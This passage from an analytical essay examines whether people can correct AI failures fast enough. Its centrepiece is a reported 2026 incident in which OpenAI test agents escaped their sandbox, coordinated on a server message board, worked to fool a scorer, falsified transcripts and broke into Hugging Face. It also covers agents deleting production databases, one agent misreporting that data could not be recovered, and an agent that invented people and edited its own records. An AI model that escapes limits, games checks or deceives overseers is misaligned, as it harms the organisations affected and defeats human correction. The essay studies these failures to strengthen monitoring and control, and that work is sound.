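Narayanan and Kapoor still think the incidents support their view that the danger will grow gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their tracks, and the public reacted fiercely. This is decent evidence that the first warnings come early, but weaker evidence that later ones will, because more capable agents may be better at hiding. Narayanan and Kapoor leave open whether the outcry will change how companies behave, which they say will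 test their framework.

Their main recommendation is now AI control, which means limiting what a model can do through measures outside it, rather than training the model itself to be better. They say that known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but that more capable agents will require new ones. They are "cautiously optimistic" that, with the right investment and policies, control can keep up. This claim is more conditional and more plausible than their original one.

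### Which tools come first and who can use them

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, was calmer than most about the intrusion. He told the Associated Press that the capabilities language models use to carry out cyberattacks also let them analyse threats and build defences.

If AI helps attackers and defenders equally, the share of failures that disable correction stays the same, so defenders need some further advantage to reduce it. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that defenders have one because they can search their own systems and fix flaws before attackers find them. Google, for example, has added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software.

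Several writers conclude that the outcome depends on which tools people build first and who may use them. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in his essay *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) for defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, especially those that don't require everyone to trust a central authority. One of his examples is Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X attach corrections to misleading posts.

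In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that limiting who develops AI gets harder as the number of developers grows, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They therefore propose adaptation, which they define as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. People can adapt by avoiding a harmful use, defending against it or remedying its effects. For example, a criminal penalty might deter someone from faking a video of a candidate, a warning label might stop voters from believing it, and a court might order a new vote if they believed it anyway.

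Bernardi and colleagues apply the same approach to cyberterrorism and to the loss of control to AI decision-makers. Remedies are harder to imagine for loss of control, because the courts or engineers who would supply them may themselves depend on the AI decision-makers. Society would therefore have to rely more on avoidance and defence.

*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt for the research organisation Forethought, extends the idea to collective judgement. It recommends speeding up AI tools that help people forecast, assess evidence and coordinate. Such tools could be unusually valuable because they would help people notice problems elsewhere, including in other AI tools. They could also help a small group coordinate against everyone else, so it matters a great deal who has them.

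Defenders may get access to a new AI system only weeks before attackers do. An older Lawfare article suggested using any system that can find new software flaws to repair them before hackers can get hold of the system. WTOP reports that in June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the federal government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. An extra month to fix flaws is useful to a company with a large security team but does little for a hospital that installs updates twice a year.

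### Finding a fault without the power to fix it

An accurate diagnosis doesn't give anyone permission to act on it, as with the hospital whose dosing software only the vendor could switch off.

In the model above, a correction rate of 0.2 per day means that correction takes five days on average. Suppose three of those days are cognitive work and two are spent waiting for somebody to approve the repair. If AI makes the cognitive work ten times faster, correction takes 2.3 days and the correction rate slightly more than doubles. Even if the cognitive work took no time, the two-day wait would limit the rate to 2.5 times its original level. If AI made the cognitive work ten times faster but also made the disabling rate ten times higher, the disabling share would rise from about 5% to about 19%.

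People with the authority to stop a failure don't always act. OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them before its agents reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) adds that automated monitors of the agents' chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but they weren't running during those tests. OpenAI owned the tests and could have stopped them at any time, but it hadn't used the inexpensive AI monitoring available to it.

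Narayanan and Kapoor reply that governments should hold companies liable for what their agents do and set standards for how companies organise themselves. Both would give managers a reason to run the monitors and act on the results. Supporters of the optimistic view could add that the authority to intervene often comes once there is evidence. Regulators found it easier to discipline makers of self-driving cars than social media companies, partly because they could show who had caused the harm. If AI makes it easier to show who caused a harm, it may indirectly make that authority easier to obtain.

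This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on politics. Kapoor and Narayanan describe the American government as impeded by veto points that have accumulated over decades. In May 2026 they could find no concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the debate support. They also warn that frustration with this slowness makes emergency powers tempting, and that such powers bypass the procedures that keep governments accountable. Using them to correct AI companies quickly could therefore make the government harder to correct.

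### Checkers that share the fault

AI is also a poor checker if it makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. Suppose a system gets 10 cases in every 100 wrong. If a checker with unrelated weaknesses misses a tenth of those errors, one gets through. If the checker is instead built on the same model, and cannot detect half of the errors but catches nine tenths of the rest, between five and six get through. The hospital or bank that bought it may still believe it has two independent safeguards.

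Software without advanced AI can mislead its testers in a similar way. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool that the health software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. The test data contained the same clue, so more tests of that kind would have made people more confident in the tool without exposing the problem.

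Deliberate deception would be worse. In the lecture series *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that current training methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks no proposed fix is dependable yet. This matters for his earlier hope that people could use alignment research done by AI systems, because developers would probably train the AI researchers and the AI checkers by similar methods.

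Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important engineering problem, and argue that better AI also makes deception easier to detect. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, use a simpler, more reliable system to oversee a more capable one, or use formal verification to prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. A proof's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, so people can benefit from an untrustworthy helper if they have a trustworthy way to check its work.

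That answers the objection quite well for software, where people can often test a repair or reproduce a fault themselves. It works less well for questions like whether a welfare policy is failing. The evidence takes years to arrive, and an agency that ran the policy with one AI system and reviewed the results with a closely related one might never discover the failure. Buying the reviewing system from a different supplier would help, provided the suppliers don't train their models in much the same way.

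### Attackers who adopt first

The optimistic case relies on slow adoption to give institutions time, and on cheap cognition to make them better at correction. These two parts also conflict, because institutions that adopt AI slowly will be slow to use it for correction. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to go through slow organisational adoption. A criminal can use a new model the day it is released, while a school district is still waiting for its budget.

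Attackers can also succeed with less reliable tools. Nageswaran (2026), in *Do humans know when to stop?*, relays an argument by John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* that AI becomes dangerous long before it becomes generally useful. A system that succeeds at half of its hacking tasks could do enormous damage, whereas one that replaces a worker has to be right nearly all the time. Unreliable tools can help with some defensive work too, since a tool that finds half of the flaws in a program is well worth having. Repairs require more reliability, because no hospital would let a system rewrite its dosing software if half of the changes made it worse.

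Kapoor and Narayanan answer with the history of fuzzers, programs that feed huge numbers of unusual inputs into software to make it fail. Anyone could download a fuzzer, and fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no person could match. Defenders still benefited more than attackers, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they tested. Attackers who use the same tool will mostly find flaws the defenders have already repaired.

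Kapoor and Narayanan don't claim that this happens automatically. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and they think AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders again. They worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, and want public funding for AI-assisted testing of those systems. Restricting access to models could help for a short time, but they estimate that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones.

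Even a specialist company like Hugging Face wanted help after the July intrusion. Its chief executive asked for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences and for the details of the attack to be released, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). The details would cost much less than the computing power and might help a small hospital more, if someone there has time to read them.

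## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion as a test of both views

People on both sides of the argument cite the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. It is a good test because the company that suffered it, the company that caused it and a team of outside investigators have all published detailed accounts. The accounts have gaps and sometimes conflict, but together they cover most of what people noticed, when they noticed it and how they responded.

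### From a missing file to an intrusion

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could hack. In each task, an agent is given software with a known vulnerability and instructed to break in only through that vulnerability. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to see what they could do without them. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public, and a very persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the research model.

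The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments that OpenAI had tried to cut off from the internet. They still needed software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from an internal server running Artifactory. Many agents used the same login, and nothing on the server hid one agent's activity from the others.

The first signs of trouble came two months before the intrusion. On 8 May OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which depended on online files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried and failed to reach them through Artifactory. Four days later another agent left a note on the Artifactory server, asking any agent that had a different file to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into a message board. By 26 May agents had used tips from the board to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI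 team noticed an agent using the board and some of the forbidden internet access.

A month later, agents gained administrator access to the server. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into the wider network. On-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run. Heavy traffic from agents crashed the server on 4 July. This time OpenAI found the administrator-level break-in, closed the hole and moved to a fresh copy of Artifactory, which erased the message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July.

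Within about a day, agents found another way onto the internet and another way to leave messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between then and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that the required route doesn't work for 30–40% of its targets, so many of these agents had impossible tasks too. Together they looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but concluded from the published ExploitGym paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting their answers, but hundreds of them kept working for days to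 fool the scorer.

The attack on Hugging Face began with agents searching for records of other ExploitGym runs that might show how the scorer worked. On 10 July, one of them found working Hugging Face logins exposed online. Early on Saturday 11 July, the same agent obtained private files from Hugging Face's servers. By that afternoon agents were running commands on the servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one process to administrator-level access to several clusters of machines.

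Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's network led its staff back to ExploitGym. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them because of the attack, according to a timeline the programmer Simon Willison built from a conference talk by OpenAI. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

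### When it began

The published accounts give different start dates because they count from different events. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes at length from Hugging Face's technical timeline, which starts at 02:28 UTC on 9 July with the first action the company could recover. The recovered logs come from an outside machine that the agents had taken over as a base, so they include about two days of preparation. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, explains that Hugging Face later corrected its wording to say that the campaign lasted about four and a half days, of which the agents spent about two and a half inside its systems.

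Wijk and colleagues start with the test runs of 7 July and the main message board on the evening of 8 July, but they too date the attack on Hugging Face's systems to 11 July. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says Hugging Face contained the intrusion on 16 July, but this seems to be a mix-up with the day it became public.

These dates don't help much in judging OpenAI. Its staff first saw the message board in late May, about eight weeks before they linked OpenAI's agents to a break-in at another company.

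### Who noticed, and who got the message

Hugging Face uses language models to separate real threats from daily noise in its security alerts. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this is how it first detected the intrusion. The optimistic case expects AI to make this kind of checking practical.

Alerting a person seems to have gone less well. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several security systems produced signals during the attack but didn't raise the severity of the alert as they should have. Tech Trenches reports that the AI system connected the signals but failed to alert the team on call. The two accounts differ on whether the software had connected the signals, but both describe a failure to escalate.

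Hugging Face's own list of repairs fits this. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and one repair is meant to get a serious signal to a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". According to the security training organisation SANS, the early probes were each too minor to trigger escalation.

OpenAI had a similar problem for much longer. Part of the trouble was detected in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Yet by OpenAI's account, when the company repaired the server, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't understand the significance of the message board. The company now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. The chain-of-thought monitors that could have warned security staff before the breach weren't running.

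In July, before OpenAI published its technical report, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that if the company had been fully unaware of its agents' activities, that would cast doubt on its ability to monitor them. The later report makes this look more like a failure to pass information on. Some people at OpenAI knew about the board, and others could have acted on it. Better AI detection would have helped with the breach itself, but it would not have made the June alert more persuasive to the staff who had already investigated it.

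### Reconstructing the attack

AI helped Hugging Face's staff a great deal with attribution once they were investigating. They had recovered about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed, and the intruding agents had disguised much of their traffic. A person who spent one minute on each action would need about 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face says its analysis agents did in hours what would usually take days. The company is judging its own work, but noze reports more specifically that a simple scan of the logs found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as the later analysis did.

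There was so much evidence because the attackers were AI agents. Hugging Face lists this volume among the main ways such agents make a defender's work harder, in a passage from its timeline quoted in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026). So part of the benefit of AI analysis was in dealing with a problem that AI had created.

Hugging Face first used Opus and Fable, two models that Anthropic hosts on its own systems, but they also refused much of the work. The investigation required sending them real attack commands, and their safeguards didn't distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it could run on its own machines. OpenAI had deliberately switched off the corresponding safeguards on the models that carried out the attack.

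Tech Trenches points out that Hugging Face could make the switch because running models is its business. A hospital in the same position might have had to wait for a vendor's permission. The refusal therefore shifted the question from attribution to authority, because another company decided what the investigators' tools would do. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test their own model before they need it, which seems sensible, but it doesn't treat the refusal as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Having such a model available is also a concrete benefit of open release, to be weighed against the difficulty of recalling a model that people have already downloaded.

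Even with these tools, Hugging Face could work out only part of what had happened. On 16 July it didn't know which model had attacked it. In its later timeline, it refers to the attacker as "the agent" and concludes that the aim was to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's records show hundreds of agents, and Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked. Much of the evidence for that was in the agents' messages and chains of thought, which OpenAI held.

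### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI let three outsiders examine those records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt came from another, Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. OpenAI had planned only one visit but invited them back after they asked about gaps in the data.

By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought, and they had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. To check how much of the incident the transcripts covered, they picked 100 random messages and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

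Three people could not have read all the transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, each a little shorter than a word on average. Reading one million tokens takes roughly 50 hours at an ordinary speed, so even if each of the 1,300 transcripts were only that long, reading them would take three people more than ten years of work. The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents and used roughly $400,000 of free API credits, which pay for the use of OpenAI's models, or about $300 per transcript. That is cheap compared with ten years of work, but expensive for anyone who has to pay for the credits.

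They call these AI analysts "often-unreliable". The analysts produced more than a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and often failed to highlight the most important findings. One analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of data.

The investigators made this worse by using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, as their analyst. They found that it often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with an innocent-looking description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that the change was malicious. A second AI analyst that reviewed the episode suggested that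 the first might have overstated how serious it was, because the other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators didn't catch either analyst lying, but they aren't confident that they would have.

They had little choice, since the investigation would have been impossible in the time without AI. But this is an unusually direct example of a checker that may share the fault it is looking for. Hugging Face's use of a different developer's model was safer in this respect, though refusals had forced that choice. OpenAI's cyber safeguards also hindered the METR and Redwood team until OpenAI lifted them.

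The transcripts were not wholly reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of at least 7% of them and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler changes they had missed. This is the most direct evidence in the case that an AI failure can damage the means of explaining it. However, the investigators found only slight damage and could still reconstruct most of what the agents had done.

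OpenAI's limits on the investigation probably excluded more evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked for an analysis of only 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give a longer official period, starting on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they reviewed date from 7 July or later. Both periods exclude the May message boards and everything agents did inside OpenAI's network after 13 July.

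The two sides agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions, mostly about the agents' instructions, actions and reasoning. They excluded how effective OpenAI's safeguards and its own investigation were, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern. METR had earlier proposed that such investigations could cover the last two. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than a hundred in the private version.

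As a result, the independent evidence is much better on what the agents did than on what people at OpenAI did. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI's own report for treating the problem as mostly prosaic and including almost no verbatim reasoning from its models or employees. For the question of correction, the employees' missing reasoning matters more than the models'. On 27 June people at OpenAI knew that agents were using a server to communicate and to move through the network, and they had the power to stop the run. Their reasons for letting it continue could show whether they had misjudged the danger, lacked information or been reluctant to interrupt the work.

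The investigators address the worry about their independence. They took no payment apart from the credits. They write that METR relies on good working relationships with AI companies, and that this reliance and the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions, and they state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond what they mark in the text. Their defence is candid and fairly good, but in it they concede that attribution here depended on the consent of the company under investigation, and that they had a reason to keep that company willing.

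### Stopping the agents and repairing the damage

Hugging Face had the authority to lock the agents out of its own systems. It also contacted Modal, the computing company that hosted the agents' outside base, to have them removed. It had no power over the agents themselves, which kept running inside OpenAI.

By 19 July, agents had broken out of their container and taken administrator-level control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. Agents from a different research model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to Artifactory. The rest of the failure kept getting worse for six days after Hugging Face had corrected its part.

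OpenAI had full authority over the agents throughout and used it thoroughly once it understood what was happening. It stopped the ExploitGym tests, disabled 311 parts of the server that agents had used for messages, removed 22 administrator accounts they had created, and started to rebuild the affected systems. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model.

No outsider could have ordered it to do any of this in June. Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and how the case differs from the Morris worm, an earlier experiment that escaped onto the internet. A prosecution might make companies more careful, but it couldn't have interrupted an attack that lasted two and a half days inside Hugging Face.

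The repairs at Hugging Face appear to have worked. The company closed the routes the agents had used, rebuilt the machines they had compromised and replaced the credentials they had taken. The agents had gained access that let them change some of its code, but the company found no unauthorised changes in the software it distributes. It found that they had read five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the tests. JFrog has also fixed the vulnerabilities the agents exploited in its product Artifactory, which benefits other users.

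Luck played some part in this outcome. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped running at once, including all eleven that the investigators' AI analysis identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably stopped all these agents, but don't know what it was. The remaining agents carried on, but activity on the board had fallen a long way by the time Hugging Face cut off their access.

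The agents also made little attempt to break anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Forlini that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to the company's cloud services, it used a setting that only simulates the result. The case is therefore a weak test of how well such damage can be remedied, because Hugging Face never had to restore deleted data or recover systems whose owners had been locked out. But the agents had taken credentials for its private network and internal messaging. An attacker that meant to do damage might have used them to keep Hugging Face's engineers from reaching the tools they needed for the repair, much as Facebook's engineers were cut off from theirs in 2021.

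### A last warning or an ordinary failure

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, thinks the intrusion may be the last such warning. Heidy Khlaaf, who specialises in the safety of AI systems, thinks a faulty objective and weak sandboxing explain it.

Khlaaf's explanation fits much of the evidence. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks and rewarded them for passing, so they looked for ways to cheat. The sandbox depended on a shared server that its makers hadn't designed to keep users apart. According to noze, one mistake in the settings at Hugging Face had given a shared account control of several clusters. These are familiar engineering failures with known fixes. Dubach similarly argues that the important controls are those around the model, such as network rules and narrow permissions, and that one test with unusually few safeguards is weak evidence of how often agents will behave like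 this.

Two facts fit this explanation less well. First, Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet more than 90% of those already active on the board joined in. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could help explain this, but the investigation didn't cover the question. If that training did contribute, the diagnosis of a faulty objective may still be right, but the fault would extend to how the agents had learned to behave, and a better-designed test wouldn't remove it. Second, OpenAI had just repaired the sandbox. It closed one hole on 5 and 6 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. That sandbox can fairly be called weak, but how strong a sandbox has to be depends on how capable the agents inside it are.

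Cotra's reading is a prediction about later failures, so this case can't confirm it. It does show what evidence people would lose if she is right. OpenAI and Hugging Face caught these agents largely because they were easy to notice. The agents set off an alarm by scanning the network, crashed a server and left thousands of failed attempts in the logs. They planned the attack on a board that investigators could later copy, and discussed it openly in their chains of thought. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, agents that altered their records did so to deceive the automatic scorer, not people. More capable agents would probably need fewer attempts, and agents trying to deceive people would have a reason to keep their plans out of the transcript.

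But "last" may be too strong, because less capable agents will remain in use and keep making easily noticed mistakes, and companies can improve their monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor find the same clumsiness encouraging because it gave the public an early warning. Khlaaf seems to have the better account of why this failure happened, but Cotra's warning is still a good reason not to assume that the next one will be as easy to see.

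### How much one corrected failure can show

The intrusion shows that AI can help a victim notice and reconstruct an attack by hundreds of agents, and that agents can tamper with the records of their own behaviour. Because it is a single case, it can't show how often either happens, or whether more capable AI raises the disabling rate by more than the correction rate.

The earlier model shows roughly how little one case should change anyone's view. In its starting scenario, about 5% of failures disable correction. In a second scenario, where harm and disabling happen ten times faster but people correct failures at the old pace, a third do. A failure therefore has a 95% chance of being corrected in the first scenario and a 67% chance in the second. Someone who considered the two scenarios equally likely should, after seeing one corrected failure, raise the probability of the first from 50%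 to about 59%.

Even that is too generous, because failures that damage detection or attribution are less likely to become public. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic has since searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour and found three in which a model had broken into a real organisation. The search is a good sign, since it suggests one company's failure can prompt another to look for its own, but two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the break-ins.

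## Whether correction can keep pace with failures at machine speed

An AI agent can do in seconds what would take a person days, so a failure may be over before anyone notices it. People correct most failures afterwards, though, and whether they can depends on what the failure affected before it ended. A fast failure that leaves the records, controls and backups intact is merely severe, even if it ruins the company that caused it.

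### Knight Capital

A software failure nearly ruined the trading firm Knight Capital on 1 August 2012. Its order router, which sent customers' orders to the stock market, still contained a retired function that a code change had broken in 2005. According to the SEC (2013), the US stock market regulator, Knight installed new code incorrectly in late July, and some orders then triggered the broken function. The router no longer registered when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent more than four million orders, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 customer orders.

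Knight ended up with several billion dollars in unwanted positions and lost more than $460 million, roughly $10 million for every minute the router ran. Finextra reports that a group of investors saved it from bankruptcy and that it later merged with another firm.

Institutions outside Knight could still correct the failure. The SEC could reconstruct the events down to the number of orders, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Detection inside the firm had also partly worked. Before the market opened, an automatic system sent staff 97 emails that identified an error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and didn't act on them that day. People therefore had time to prevent the failure before the fast part of it began.

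Even if someone had diagnosed the fault and stopped the router within five minutes of the start of trading, which would have been very fast, Knight would have lost about $50 million at the average rate. Only a preset limit could have stopped it sooner. The SEC found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and that its financial controls couldn't stop the firm from exceeding its own capital limits.

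The circuit breakers that markets introduced after the Flash Crash are limits of this kind, because they halt trading automatically. A halt gives people time to work at their own speed, though it doesn't repair anything itself. It protects the market more than the firm with the faulty software, which needs its own limits.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model to conclude that only structural prevention put in place beforehand can reduce the part of risk that is both systematic and irreversible. Gruetzemacher reaches a similar conclusion about impossible cases. The paper's conclusion is partly true by definition, but it is a good reason to ask which losses a given failure could make irreversible, and to put the limits there.

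### Deleted databases and deleted backups

In July 2025, an AI agent made by the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database and then told him that recovery was impossible. The data was recoverable, but a customer who trusted the agent might have stopped trying to recover it.

An April 2026 deletion at PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses, went further. The company was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credentials problem. It tried to solve this by deleting a storage volume at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The volume held the live database and its backups. Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, adds that the agent had instructions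 not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly asked for them.

An AI coding agent running Claude deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds. Jeremy Crane, PocketOS's founder, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway let a single command erase a volume and its backups without asking for confirmation, and the agent's access credentials worked far beyond the staging environment. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. PocketOS began to rebuild its records by hand, though PC Gamer says the incident ended well thanks to Railway's help.

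Crane seems to be right about the surrounding systems. Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds, but a deletion that took an hour on a Friday night would probably have destroyed the backups too. If PocketOS had kept a recent copy somewhere the agent's credentials didn't work, the same deletion would have been a minor disruption. PocketOS lost its own means of recovery, and its customers got their data back because another company could still help.

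Criminals now do deliberately what this agent did by accident. Ransomware groups lock up a victim's data and demand payment. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), a summary of investigations by Google's security firm Mandiant, these groups increasingly attack the backups, the login systems and the software that runs the victim's virtual machines, so that the victim has to pay or rebuild. They also move faster. One group often breaks in and passes the access to another, and the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025.

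Slow intruders can also disable correction. Kutscher reports that some spies stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, while many organisations keep their logs for only 90. By the time these organisations found the intruder, they had deleted the evidence of how it got in. Kutscher doesn't consider 2025 a year in which AI directly caused breaches, and attributes the vast majority of breaches to ordinary human and systemic failures. So attackers were already learning to disable recovery without much help from AI, and AI could make it easier for more of them to do so.

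### Three days to notice and an hour to stop

Response times often include both the time people take to notice a failure and the time they take to stop it. The two can differ greatly, as they did in an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

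AISI's security team received an alert on the morning of Tuesday 28 July 2026. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had stopped every run and isolated the relevant machines. But the behaviour had begun on Saturday 25 July, so the earliest of it went unnoticed for 2 to 3.5 days. Halving the time to detection would have saved at least a day, compared with at most half an hour from halving the time to containment.

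The alert also depended on luck. AISI had no live monitoring of the exercise, so the alert came from general security monitoring, which picked up an agent sending data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on the code-sharing site GitHub. An agent on an ordinary connection might have carried on for longer.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the change. The agent couldn't proceed without the maintainer's approval, however fast it worked, so the project's ordinary rules slowed the attack to human speed. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and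 depended on human vigilance.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It can't yet tell when the agents understood that their targets were real, and some had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often agents behave like this, but the gap between detection and containment doesn't depend on what the agents believed. AISI is now building monitoring that can block such actions as they happen.

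### How long software flaws stay open

Software flaws provide much more data on speed, because companies record when someone publishes a flaw, when attackers first exploit it and when users repair it. The figures differ, partly because they measure different things. VulnCheck, whose results appear in Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*, counts from publication and includes only flaws that attackers later exploit. The Google figures in Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* count from the release of a patch, so a negative number means that attackers exploited the flaw before the patch came out. For repair times, CyberScoop reports Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organisations, Infosecurity Magazine's *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* covers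 an analysis by the credit rating agency Moody's, and Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) gives results from customers of the security company Synack.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure | Compiled by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time to exploitation, relative to the patch | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) | Google |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) | VulnCheck |
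| Median time to patch a flaw fully | 32 days (2024) | 43 days (2025) | Verizon |
| Median time to patch a flaw that attackers are known to exploit | not given | 87 days (data from February 2026) | Moody's |
| Mean time to repair | 63 days (2024) | 38 days (2025) | Synack |

Exploitation is getting faster on both measures, but claims that attackers now need only hours are less well supported. The Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, puts the average time to exploitation below 20 hours. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026) cites that figure and points to a critique of its relevance. VulnCheck also found that the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

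Synack's customers repaired flaws much faster than before, but organisations that pay for continuous security testing are probably better run than most. In Verizon's broader sample, repair slowed. Organisations fully fixed 26% of the flaws that a US government list identifies as under attack, compared with 38% a year earlier.

Attackers have quickly targeted some flaws that AI found. An AI research agent found one in BeyondTrust's remote-access software, and Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that one group exploited it within four days of publication and five more groups did so within a week. In October 2026, a researcher used AI to find PHP2Shell, a set of flaws in the programming language PHP that had gone unnoticed for over ten years. Four days before the official patch, a cloud company detected an attempt to exploit it, according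 to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*.

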